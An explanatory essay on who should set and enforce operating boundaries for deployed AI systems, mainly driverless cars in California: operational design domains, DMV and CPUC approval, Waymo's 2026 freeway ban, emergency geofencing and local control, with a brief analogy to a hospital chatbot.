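# Who should define the operating boundaries of a deployed AI system

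## What an operating boundary is

An operating boundary is the set of conditions under which a deployed AI system may run. For a driverless taxi, the conditions are mostly physical, such as which streets it may use, how fast it may drive and in what weather. For a chatbot, they are the tasks and subjects it may take on and the kinds of user it may serve. The company that built the system, the organisation that uses it or a government could set these conditions, or several of these parties could do so at once with no clear order of authority.

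Driverless cars are the easier place to start, because their engineers have had to write boundaries down in some detail and have a fairly settled vocabulary for doing it.

### The operational design domain

Most of that vocabulary comes from J3016, which defines the terms of driving automation and is published by SAE International (2021), a standards body for vehicle engineers. The relevant term is operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on place, weather or time of day, or the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver, also have an ODD. Only a system at Level 5, the top of SAE's scale, has none,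 because it can go wherever a typical human driver reasonably could.

SAE's definition is still in use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, though it lists it as due for revision. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) extends the term to remotely driven cars, a use SAE did not write it for.

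An ODD describes the conditions a developer designed a system for, which may differ from the conditions the system can handle. SAE acknowledges in a footnote that the limits may also reflect business considerations, such as revenue potential, so a developer may leave out a district that its cars could handle. A developer may also design a car for rain without making it safe in rain. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) blurs the distinction between design and capability by equating the ODD, in its introduction, with the conditions in which a system "can perform" the driving task safely.

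ISO 34503 is still the best guide to writing out an ODD. It divides attributes into three groups. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are things that move, including the car itself. The table below arranges a short ODD for downtown Detroit under those headings. Its conditions come from a sample in the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020), an industry guide with contributions from Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's self-driving unit.

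| Attribute group | Conditions in the Detroit example |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less, between I-75, I-375, M-10 and Atwater Street; lanes at least 12 feet wide; road wet or dry, but with no standing water or snow cover. Excluded: the area around the police department and the Department of Public Safety, and work zones as needed |
| Environmental conditions | Sun at or above the horizon; at most light rain or light snow; wind up to 31 mph; a working cellular connection |
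| Dynamic elements | Rush-hour traffic allowed; the car itself travels at 35 mph or less |

Most of these entries need numeric limits. ISO's text defines "light rain" as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, and a developer whose system can't cope with anything heavier should specify the ODD at that level of detail. Conditions also interact, so a car might have a top speed of 70 km/h on a dry day and 40 km/h in rain. Limits can also depend on duration, so that two minutes of heavy rain fall inside the boundary and a third minute falls outside. Under ISO's rules, a broad entry includes everything within it, so a developer who includes a zone includes every part of it except what the developer explicitly leaves out.

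That last rule matters because real ODDs have become very broad. The intended California ODD of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is shorter than the Detroit example but commits the company to far more. In a statement dated 14 August 2026, Waymo (2026) said it includes all types of roadway, all speed limits, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions", except widespread snow or ice. By Electrek's (2026) count, it covers 18 counties, day and night.

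The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium and ISO already disagree about who can write an ODD. The consortium says that an ODD is part of the product's design and "does not lend itself to external specification", apart from particular limits that regulators impose. It adds that no third party could discover a car's complete ODD by testing. This view suits a group of manufacturers, but the point about testing is hard to deny because the conditions combine in so many ways. Under ISO's approach, a city council buying a driverless transport service can write its own ODD, and the developer then has to show that its system fits. ISO also has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the real conditions where a system will run, which may include some that the developer never designed for.

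### Capability, permission and enforcement

Much confusion about operating boundaries comes from running three different ones together.

The capability boundary encloses the conditions under which the system actually works safely. Nobody observes it directly, so developers estimate it from tests, simulation and experience on the road, and their estimates can be wrong.

The permission boundary marks the conditions under which someone with authority allows the system to run. A developer's ODD is at first only a description. Where the law requires state approval, that approval turns the description into a permission. If different authorities grant separate permissions, the system may run only where they overlap.

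The enforced boundary is the limit outside which a technical mechanism prevents the system from running. The simplest example is a geofence, a perimeter on a digital map that the car will not normally cross while it is driving itself. Weather limits are harder to enforce. ISO expects the driving software to keep comparing its surroundings with the ODD, to anticipate an exit in good time, and not to start outside the ODD. But the software may not track the condition named in the written ODD. The consortium explains that "moderate rain" in an ODD need not mean that the car measures rainfall. The phrase stands in for how much rain obscures the sensors, and gives people a reasonable, inexact idea of when they can expect a ride.

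### Where the boundaries come apart

It is useful to name the three boundaries separately because they do not always coincide. In some cases in California over the past year, Waymo's boundaries differed from one another.

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a registry of incidents, one Waymo car blocked traffic at a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo's ODD covers all rain and "other conditions", so the cars were probably within their permission when they stalled, which would make this permitted but unsafe operation. SAE lists flooded roads among the conditions that human drivers can also be unable to handle, so the failure was more in having cars on those streets than in how they drove. Waymo said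 it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. In effect, the company manually set a tighter boundary for one day than the one the state had approved.

Operation that is safe but forbidden is harder to document, because someone has to establish that the forbidden operation would have been safe. SAE gives the hypothetical example of a system that can drive on every road in the United States but is legally barred from Canada and Mexico. SAE would still class it as Level 5, because the limit is legal and not technological. The nearest real case is a delay in California. According to Waymo (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a wider ODD for the company, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, and with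 it the expansion of the service, on 14 August 2026. For almost nine months, Waymo could not extend its driverless service to the wider conditions that the Department had approved. Treating this as a case of safe but forbidden operation assumes that the cars were safe in those cities throughout. The Department's approval is some evidence that they were, but the Commission was assessing passenger safety, which is a partly separate matter.

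A rule can fail when no working mechanism enforces it, as happened when Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Five months later the company recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 after more cars entered closed lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Driving there was forbidden but technically possible. A geofence works because a car can check its position against a fixed map, but a lane closure may be a few cones that a road crew put out an hour ago, and the ban works only if the software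 detects the cones and interprets them correctly.

The same recall produced the opposite mismatch, in which freeways are permitted but, for now, blocked. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries into closed lanes and reported that Waymo had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways altogether. The list of roads in Waymo's August statement includes freeways. Blocking them seems right, because a developer that learns its capability boundary is narrower than it thought can tighten the enforced boundary faster than any agency could amend a permission. Such a block can also be a nuisance if it keeps people from a service that would have been safe and lawful.

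### Stopping safely, and arguing that a system is safe

In the engineering of driverless cars, a minimal risk condition is the "stable, stopped condition" that SAE expects a driving system to reach when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop on the shoulder or, in some circumstances, in its current lane. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), objected that a car that loses its sensors in a collision with a deer and stops in live traffic would meet this definition. He proposed judging the stop by what a fully working system could have done with the same car on the same road.

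A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For a car, the University of York's guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* says developers must show that the vehicle drives safely within its conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It adds that developers may have to narrow the conditions if they lack enough evidence.

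### A boundary with no map

Suppose a hospital pays for access to a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. The hospital sets it up as a chatbot to help patients understand their discharge instructions, such as which tablets to take and when, how to change a dressing, and which symptoms mean they should come back. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the hospital, which puts it to use in a particular setting, is the deployer. Waymo is both in its own taxi service because it builds the driving system and runs the cars, which is one reason responsibility is easier to trace there.

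The chatbot is built on a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and has no single intended use. The same model could draft a lease or write a poem about the car park. It has no streets or speed limits that could define its boundary, and it is an open question whether anyone could write an ODD for it.

The three boundaries still apply to the chatbot. Its capability boundary might include rewriting a wound-care leaflet in plain words but exclude advising on whether to skip a dose of a blood thinner, and the hospital may not know exactly where that boundary lies. Its permission boundary consists of the developer's usage policy (the published rules on what customers may do with the model), the hospital's own rules, and any applicable law. Its enforced boundary consists of the instructions the hospital has written for the model and any filters on its inputs and outputs. Such instructions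 are a weaker barrier than a geofence because a model can fail to follow them.

The same mismatches can occur with the chatbot. If the hospital allows questions about medicines and the chatbot gets a drug interaction wrong, the use was permitted but unsafe. If the model could explain the leaflet accurately in Portuguese but the hospital has approved only English, a safe use is forbidden. A patient who persuades the chatbot to diagnose a new rash is using it in a way that is forbidden but technically possible. And if a filter blocks every message containing the word "overdose", a parent who asks how much of a child's painkiller is too much gets no answer to a question that the hospital meant to allow.

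The taxi and the chatbot raise the same three questions: who has the authority to set the boundary, who knows enough to put it in the right place, and who can check that the system stays inside it. These may be different parties. The hospital's nurses know which instructions patients tend to misread, the developer knows more about how the model fails, and a regulator with power over both may never see a conversation.

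## The developer declares and the state approves: driverless cars in California

In California, the developer of a driverless car proposes the operating boundary, and the state approves or rejects it and can later narrow it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and under what conditions the car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it.

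The Department announced its new rules on 28 April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a year after publishing a first draft for comment. Any driving on public roads outside a testing programme counts as deployment and requires a separate permit. An analysis for the California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver in the car, but only "one or two" with a permit to deploy.

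### What the developer has to declare

Under section 228.08(a)(3) of the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer (the rules' term for the developer) first identifies the operational design domain (ODD) for which it designed its cars. It must also certify that it designed the cars to enforce this limit, so that they are "incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside the ODD.

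Section 228.08(a)(4) then requires the manufacturer either to list the common or restricted conditions in which its cars cannot drive themselves, or cannot do so reliably, or to explain how the system disengages safely in those conditions. Examples include bad weather, certain kinds of traffic or road, and geofenced areas. The manufacturer must also describe how the car recognises weather bad enough to require a minimal risk condition.

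Section 228.08(a)(6) requires the manufacturer to describe what the car does if it ends up outside its ODD. The car might hand over to a human or remote driver, stop, or keep going until it can stop safely. This plan is needed even though the car must also be designed not to leave its ODD, because no mechanism can keep fog from rolling in halfway through a trip.

As evidence, a manufacturer of ordinary cars must have driven at least 50,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" (section 228.08(a)(1)). Even if a car covers all 50,000 miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles. This figure comes from the usual rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of miles to get an upper limit at 95% confidence. American drivers have a police-recorded crash roughly once in half a million miles.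 The mileage test can therefore expose a bad system, but it is too short to show that a system drives as safely as a person.

A company that declares every type of road at every hour must test throughout that ODD, but the rule also sets no minimum mileage for any particular part of it, such as freeways, night driving or roadworks. The standard for heavy trucks is stricter. Their manufacturers must drive 500,000 miles under a permit to test with a driver and another 500,000 under a permit to test without one. They must test "in all conditions" in which they intend the system to work, though some of the miles may be in other states.

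Since mileage proves so little, much depends on the safety case. The manufacturer has to describe one that covers five subjects:

- functional safety, which concerns faults in hardware and software
- the safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as when a working camera sees traffic cones and the software misreads them
- the safety of the AI components
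- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The California DMV receives a description of the case but not all the evidence behind it. It explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also chose not to impose a single safety standard because it recognises that no overarching one exists for driving systems. Instead, manufacturers explain which standards and methods they used. The DMV may call in outside experts to help it review the case.

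The manufacturer also certifies that its driving system obeys the state's traffic code and local ordinances within the ODD, except where safety requires otherwise, and that it has a process for updating its maps as the road changes (section 228.08(a)(12)). It sends local authorities written notice of the ODD and the start date. It also certifies that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that the cars are safe to deploy. Someone at the company signs each plan and report under penalty of perjury. The application fee is $3,275.

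### How the Department decides

The Department has 30 business days to tell the manufacturer whether its application is complete. If the details are deficient, the Department issues a notice of correction. An application not approved within a year can lapse. For a car with no driver, the Department must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving the application.

Under section 228.10(e), the Department "shall approve" an application if the paperwork is complete and the manufacturer's testing satisfies the Department that the system does not pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Officials therefore have no ground in that section for refusing an application just because they think a city already has enough robotaxis or would prefer a smaller service area. If the Department refuses an application, the manufacturer can ask for a hearing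 within 60 days.

The section gives no crash rate or comparison with human drivers to define unreasonable risk, so the Department has a good deal of discretion over the standard. It depends on the developer for most of the facts, which is hard to avoid. If the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium is right that no outsider can discover a car's complete ODD by testing it, even a state laboratory with its own test track would have to start from the manufacturer's account. The arrangement works best when the developer understands its own system and reports on it candidly, and it offers much less protection when an honest developer is mistaken.

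### Widening the boundary and cutting it back

Once the Department has issued a permit, it has no expiry date. The company needs fresh approval if it wants to do any of the following (section 228.12(b)):

- change the level of automation on SAE's scale
- drive on a new type of road
- raise the car's maximum speed by more than 15 mph above the approved figure
- drive in a new geographic area
- remove one of the restricted conditions it declared
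- add a new make or model of vehicle
- change its days or hours of operation

An amended application for an ordinary car needs an updated safety case and another 25,000 miles of testing across the intended ODD. The company may not deploy the change until the Department approves it.

The speed threshold is generous for slow vehicles. A shuttle with an approved maximum of 25 mph could raise it to 40 mph on the same roads without a new application, and at 40 it would carry more than two and a half times as much energy into a crash. A further increase of 15 mph would require a new application, because the threshold applies to the total increase over the speed in the approved permit.

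A change of hours is the only item on the list that requires a company to ask before it does less than its permit allows. Waymo uses this freedom in the ODD statement attached to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Under the heading "Dynamic Operating Parameters", the company reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather. The approved ODD is thus an outer limit, and Waymo changes its actual operating boundary within that limit without telling the public what it is on a given day.

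The Department can also tighten the outer limit. Section 228.22 allows it to reduce the number of cars, shorten their hours, require a human test driver in them again, or restrict the ODD by area, road type or weather. It normally gives 30 days' written notice, but if it finds an "imminent hazard", the restriction takes effect immediately. The company may then ask for a hearing within five days, and the Department must hold one within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The Department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied with the company's data on how it has dealt with the problem.

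These partial measures let the Department act without taking a permit away. Cruise, a former rival of Waymo's, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. With partial measures, a dispute over a dangerous type of road need not stop a service on every other road.

### The one road limit the state drew itself

For most vehicles, the Department waits for the developer to propose where they will go. Heavy trucks are the exception. Under section 228.08(a)(3)(A), a driverless heavy truck may not use a local road with a posted limit of 25 mph or less unless the road lies on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres, charging stations and other non-residential facilities, and is open to trucks of that weight. (The Department also excludes some vehicles by type or cargo, such as those carrying hazardous materials that require a warning placard,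 but those limits do not concern particular roads.)

The Department's reason was that such limits tend to apply to complex streets in residential neighbourhoods, school zones and dense city centres. A speed limit is a crude measure of complexity, since some 25 mph roads run past warehouses and some faster ones run past schools. But a posted limit is public, a truck's map can include it, and a police officer can read it off a sign. Those are considerable advantages over a rule that forbids "complex" streets and leaves each company to work out which ones they are.

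The Department's draft would have made truck companies submit every route and local road they planned to use. Commenters objected that the list would be burdensome to maintain, especially as fleets grew, and the Department agreed and dropped the requirement. It said it would instead judge whether trucks could handle their ODD from the safety case, regular operational data, and information about incidents, which it has the power to demand.

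This was probably a sensible trade, because official approval of every street would soon go out of date, and officials in Sacramento are unlikely to know which of ten thousand streets has a bad junction. But a route list would have let somebody look for that junction before a truck arrived, whereas incident data come in afterwards. Some of the lost information is still available, because the notice to local authorities must list the public roads where the vehicles will operate, and the Department gets a copy.

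### The Public Utilities Commission

A company needs more than a deployment permit to sell rides. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the Department deals with safe driving and the Commission with what happens to the passenger. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides must also file a Passenger Safety Plan, which explains how riders will find the right car, how they will reach a person during the trip, and what the company will do if someone threatens them inside or outside the vehicle.

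If a larger ODD would materially affect that plan, the company files a revised one. The Commission's staff then check whether it meets requirements the commissioners have already set. Waymo has gone through this process three times since its first approval in August 2023.

| Area added to Waymo's ODD | Department approved | Waymo filed with the Commission | Commission staff approved |
|---|---|---|---|
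| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| Further parts of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of northern and southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

Waymo caused part of the delay in the last round by waiting 68 days before filing. In May the Commission's staff asked for more information on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo answered two weeks later.

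San Diego's public transit agency protested. It feared that stalled robotaxis would block streets and trolley tracks, and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also wanted protection for the taxi trade and a say for local governments. The staff replied that safe operation on the road was a matter for the Department, and that the agency's other requests were policy questions for a separate rulemaking. This answer follows from the division of labour, but it means that the Commission, which has a formal procedure for protests, could not consider the one about blocked tracks. The Department could consider it, but section 228.10 provides only for public notice, not for a right of protest.

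The Commission's other move in 2026 is a set of draft rules, which Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed on 4 September in *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026). They would have no legal effect unless the commissioners voted for them, on 8 October at the earliest. The rules would require more companies to publish a plain summary of their ODD, with a map, road types, speeds, hours and weather, and to update it within one business day of the Department approving a change. Tesla objected that an ODD contains trade secrets. Baker responded by limiting the duty to those broad headings and leaving out the underlying technical detail. That seems enough to meet the objection, because the Department already posts much the same information for driverless cars.

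Baker's draft would also require a company whose permit the Department has suspended and then restored to show the Commission's staff that it had resolved the cause of the suspension before carrying passengers again. The draft would let companies in the driverless pilot programme serve airports that consent in writing.

Baker turned down a proposal from Los Angeles's transport department that looks more important after the events of November. The department wanted companies to file a new 30-day attestation when they made certain changes to their ODD, such as adding freeways. The Commission had introduced the attestation so that fleets would gain experience on California's roads before carrying passengers. Waymo argued that an established company already had that experience, and Baker agreed. But experience on city streets may not carry over to freeways.

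### Waymo on the freeway

The state allowed Waymo to sell freeway rides well before the company was ready to, so for a time Waymo's own operating boundary was tighter than the state's. The Commission's approval of March 2024 covered freeways around San Francisco and in parts of Los Angeles County. According to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024), Waymo had until then tested on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver and had no date for opening the service.

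After the service opened, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May 2026, and the company paused its freeway rides that month. Its federal recall report in June described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By 29 July the cars were returning to freeways, according to Holt (2026) in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

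They ran for a little over three months. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which officers slow the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it.

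On 11 November, the Department used its power to impose an immediate restriction and barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order covered both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It became public on 17 November, when *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported the finding of an "imminent hazard". Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for the Department, said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were at work, and had done so again after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May incidents. His wording suggests that the state also had some part in the first closure, although most accounts describe it as Waymo's own pause.

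The order had no force outside California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five markets that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway testing with trained staff behind the wheel. The pause is Waymo's decision alone in Arizona, Florida and Texas, but in California freeways are now also outside the company's state permission.

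The pause was still in effect on 20 November, when *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) covered it. By early December, there were no reports that the Department had lifted its restriction. The Department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, but it has given no timetable.

### A developer's judgment of its own boundary

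Waymo misjudged its freeway capability twice, and the second mistake is more serious. A company can be forgiven for not foreseeing every arrangement of cones and signs. But by July, Waymo knew exactly which situation its cars had failed in, had recalled them over it, and had evidently concluded that they were fit to go back. Three cars then made much the same error at a single site. Because the whole fleet runs closely related software, a fault like this can appear wherever the same conditions occur.

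That shared software is also why the national pause was right. A failure near Burlingame is evidence about the cars in Phoenix, whoever regulates them, and Waymo could act on it in four states at once, which no state agency could do. But according to the public timeline, Waymo paused everywhere only after California's order, not straight after the incidents of 5 and 6 November. The pause is therefore not a clear example of a developer discovering and correcting its own limit unaided.

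The state did not catch the problem in advance either. The Department approved Waymo's current ODD in November 2025, five months before the new rules, so the episode doesn't show whether a safety case under those rules would have exposed the problem. There is reason to doubt that it would have. Waymo's ODD includes all types of roadway, so a coned-off freeway lane was probably inside it. A certificate that the cars cannot drive themselves outside their ODD would not have helped, because the cars failed to handle something within the declared boundary. In general, the broader the ODD, the less such a certificate rules out.

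The remedy was broad for a related reason. The Department was mainly concerned about roadworks, but it closed the entire freeway network to Waymo because an order to stay out of construction zones would have depended on the same faulty detection. It had to close a larger area that the cars could recognise, which also prevented some safe driving.

By another measure, the Department was restrained. Section 228.24(b)(5) allows it to immediately suspend any cars whose driving system is under an open federal recall. Waymo's November recall covered its whole fleet, so the rule as written would let the Department take every Waymo in California off the road.

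Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and that these were "largely isolated incidents". It said it took public feedback seriously and was working with the Department to resume. In earlier disputes, it has also cited its overall safety record, claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury.

Outside studies had similar results. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an opinion piece written two months before the ban, cites a July 2026 report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found driverless Waymos in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The piece also cites a 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Based on this evidence,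 the writer saw "really no downside" to letting Waymo expand.

The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, but they do little to settle whether the cars should have been on freeways in November. Waymo said in its January filing that its published comparison used human benchmarks for surface streets. If the 95% and 82% figures still rest on that comparison, they are not evidence about freeways. Crash rates also leave out near misses, such as a car driving through a closed lane while the crew happens to be standing elsewhere. It is hard to call the entries "isolated" after more than a dozen in the first recall and 11 in the second, even if they are rare per mile driven.

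The best argument on Waymo's side is that riders who can't take a driverless car on the freeway may go with a human driver instead. If the driverless trip is safer, each one that the order prevents may add a little risk, and the total could outweigh the danger to road crews. Waymo could make that argument properly by publishing crash rates for its freeway miles alone, next to those of human drivers on the same freeways.

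## What cities and national governments may decide about driverless cars

In California's approval process, a city is mainly the recipient of a letter. Some governments give their cities a larger part, and some American states give theirs none. From weakest to strongest, the powers a city can hold over driverless cars are roughly these:

- Notice: the company tells the city where and when its cars will drive. California requires this.
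- Consultation: whoever approves the service must first hear the city's opinion, but may disagree with it. Japan gives its mayors this right.
- Temporary exclusion: local officials can order the cars out of an area for a limited time. California has allowed this in emergencies since July 2026.
- Consent: a certain kind of service cannot start in the city until the city agrees. British taxi-licensing authorities have this power over robotaxis.
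- Veto: the city can keep driverless cars off its streets altogether, even if the state approves of them. New York City comes closest, though only for testing.

The order is rough because a power can be strong but brief. A fire captain who can clear six blocks for three hours has more control over those blocks during that time than a mayor who has only been consulted. Consent and veto differ mainly in breadth. For example, a British council can refuse consent to a robotaxi service, but that refusal doesn't keep privately owned self-driving cars off its roads.

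### What a Californian city is told

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the final text of the state's 2026 rules. Under section 228.08(a)(5), a manufacturer must certify that it has sent written notice to the local authorities wherever it plans to deploy. The notice contains the operational design domain (ODD), all public roads the vehicles will use, the start date, the days and times of operation, and a contact person's name and details.

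The manufacturer certifies in its application that it has told the city about its plan, so the city should know before the DMV decides. A city engineer could then write to the DMV about a bad junction, but the rule gives the city no right to a reply.

The road list is more useful for a small service than for a large one. If a shuttle runs on three streets, the fire service can use the list to see exactly where to expect the vehicle. Waymo's ODD is so broad that a full list for one of its cities would include nearly every street.

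Cities can also affect driverless cars indirectly, through traffic rules that apply to everyone. The manufacturer must update its system to comply with any new local driving ordinance, such as a lower speed limit or a ban on a left turn, by the date it takes effect. State law limits which traffic rules a city may make, and general rules do not let a city treat driverless cars differently from human drivers. They may still resolve a fair number of practical complaints, since a junction that robotaxis handle badly may also work poorly for people.

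### Two minutes to clear an area

California's emergency geofencing law gives local officials their one direct power over where the cars go. The law is section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), and it took effect on 1 July 2026. It works in four steps:

1. An emergency service tells a company that it wants to be able to send geofencing messages. The company has 30 business days to provide whatever information the service needs to do so.
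2. In an emergency, an official sends a message that identifies the area. A street address, an intersection or a set of coordinates will do. The official also states how long the cars should stay away, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.
3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The official can extend the period if the emergency goes on.

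Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can send these messages. The law gives this power to officials carrying out their duties, so a city council cannot create a geofence by vote.

Two minutes is fast for a legal order, but a car travelling at 25 mph covers more than 0.8 miles in that time. For a car already in the way, the law also requires the company to staff a telephone line and answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials beside the car must be able to reach a remote operator just as quickly, and that operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let the official move it.

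By law, the Department may not approve a larger ODD for a robotaxi company unless the company certifies that it complies with the duties on telephone lines, voice links and access to any override controls. The Department's own rules add geofencing to what a manufacturer of lighter vehicles must certify. Heavy trucks are exempt from several of these duties, but the statute's two-minute rule applies to them.

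The California DMV (2025) originally proposed a stronger power. Its April 2025 draft defined an "avoidance area" as a place where driverless operation was prohibited until the agency that sent the message allowed it to resume. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the DMV agreed. Under the adopted definition, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to stay away for the period the official specified.

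Under the draft, the exclusion would have lasted until somebody lifted it. Now it expires unless somebody extends it, and a battalion chief in the middle of a fire may be too busy to do so. The company's duty is also now to send the order rather than to keep its cars out of the area, so a company that sends it within 90 seconds has apparently met the two-minute rule even if one of its cars then drives in.

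The state's announcement, reprinted by Sierra Daily News, describes the power in firmer terms than these. It says that cars inside the zone must leave, that no others may enter, and that a company that breaches these rules may have its permit restricted or suspended. The Department could probably justify such a penalty under its general power to act against an unreasonable risk. Its case would be simpler if the rule itself prohibited entry, and on this point the draft seems better than the final version.

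The law is also limited to emergencies, which it defines as sudden and unexpected occurrences that demand immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. That includes a gas leak but not a planned marathon or most roadworks, so the law would have been little help with the freeway closures that Waymo's cars entered in 2026.

California has since added to the companies' duties, though the new duties are not yet in force. State law did not require a company to send anyone to the scene when its car crashed or blocked a road, a gap that Conklin (2026) complained about on behalf of the League of California Cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. Conklin supported SB 1246, which sets statewide emergency response standards for remote operators and for local technicians who deal with incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill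 on 30 September 2026, according to *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA), and its provisions become operative on 1 July 2028, according to CalMatters (2026).

### San Diego asks for more

San Diego's leaders want much more power over driverless cars. Their campaign began in the taxi trade, which the city's transit agency, the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), also regulates. In November 2025, the agency's taxi committee heard a proposal to protect drivers' livelihoods and give San Diego a say in "whether and how" driverless cars operate there, according to minutes published by San Diego MTS (2025). The suggested next steps were formal protests to both state agencies and a resolution by the transit board.

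On 15 January 2026, the board voted 12 to 1 to urge the legislature and the governor to restore local control and communities' right to vote on driverless services (Times of San Diego, 2026). The transit agency and its taxi committee then protested to the Public Utilities Commission, which still approved Waymo's expansion in August. On 14 September, the city council voted unanimously to urge state leaders to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars can operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Local transport officials repeated the demand in November, after the state's freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

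One of the campaign's three main arguments is about work. In a statement quoted in KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026), two council members said that thousands of San Diegans earn their living as taxi, rideshare and delivery drivers. The council's resolution also called for protections for workers affected by AI. The taxi committee added that it is unfair for local regulators to oversee local taxis but not robotaxis.

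Another argument is about disruption, mainly the fear that stalled cars will block streets and trolley tracks. The last argument is about democracy: a statement in City of San Diego's *MTS Board Passes Resolution to Push Back on Driverless Vehicle Expansion* (2026) said that driverless cars should operate on terms that reflect the community's values, and called the campaign "pro-worker, pro-safety, and pro-democracy."

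Waymo's main reply was that the state had already considered local control and rejected it. San Francisco had once asked the Commission to limit deployment to pilots run jointly by companies and local authorities. The Commission refused because this would create a "patchwork of local regulations" and give each city "veto power" over the terms of any service, and Waymo (2026) quoted that decision against San Diego. The latest expansion added Oakland, Berkeley, Sacramento, Long Beach, Anaheim, San Diego, Chula Vista and many other cities. If each city had a veto, a trip between neighbouring cities could depend on the votes of two councils.

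Waymo also pointed out that no other local agency in the new territory had protested. That is weak evidence that the others were content, because a city such as Oakland could reasonably have expected a protest to fail. The California Public Utilities Commission explained that a protest may not rely on policy objections when a company is following the Commission's existing rules, and it had already rejected similar arguments from San Francisco.

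Waymo's supporters are a bigger problem for the campaign. The company counted 29 letters on behalf of 111 organisations, many of which represent blind, disabled or older people. The San Diego chapter of the National Federation of the Blind was among those that wrote again in May. A local veto may deprive people who can't drive of a service that people a few miles away still have.

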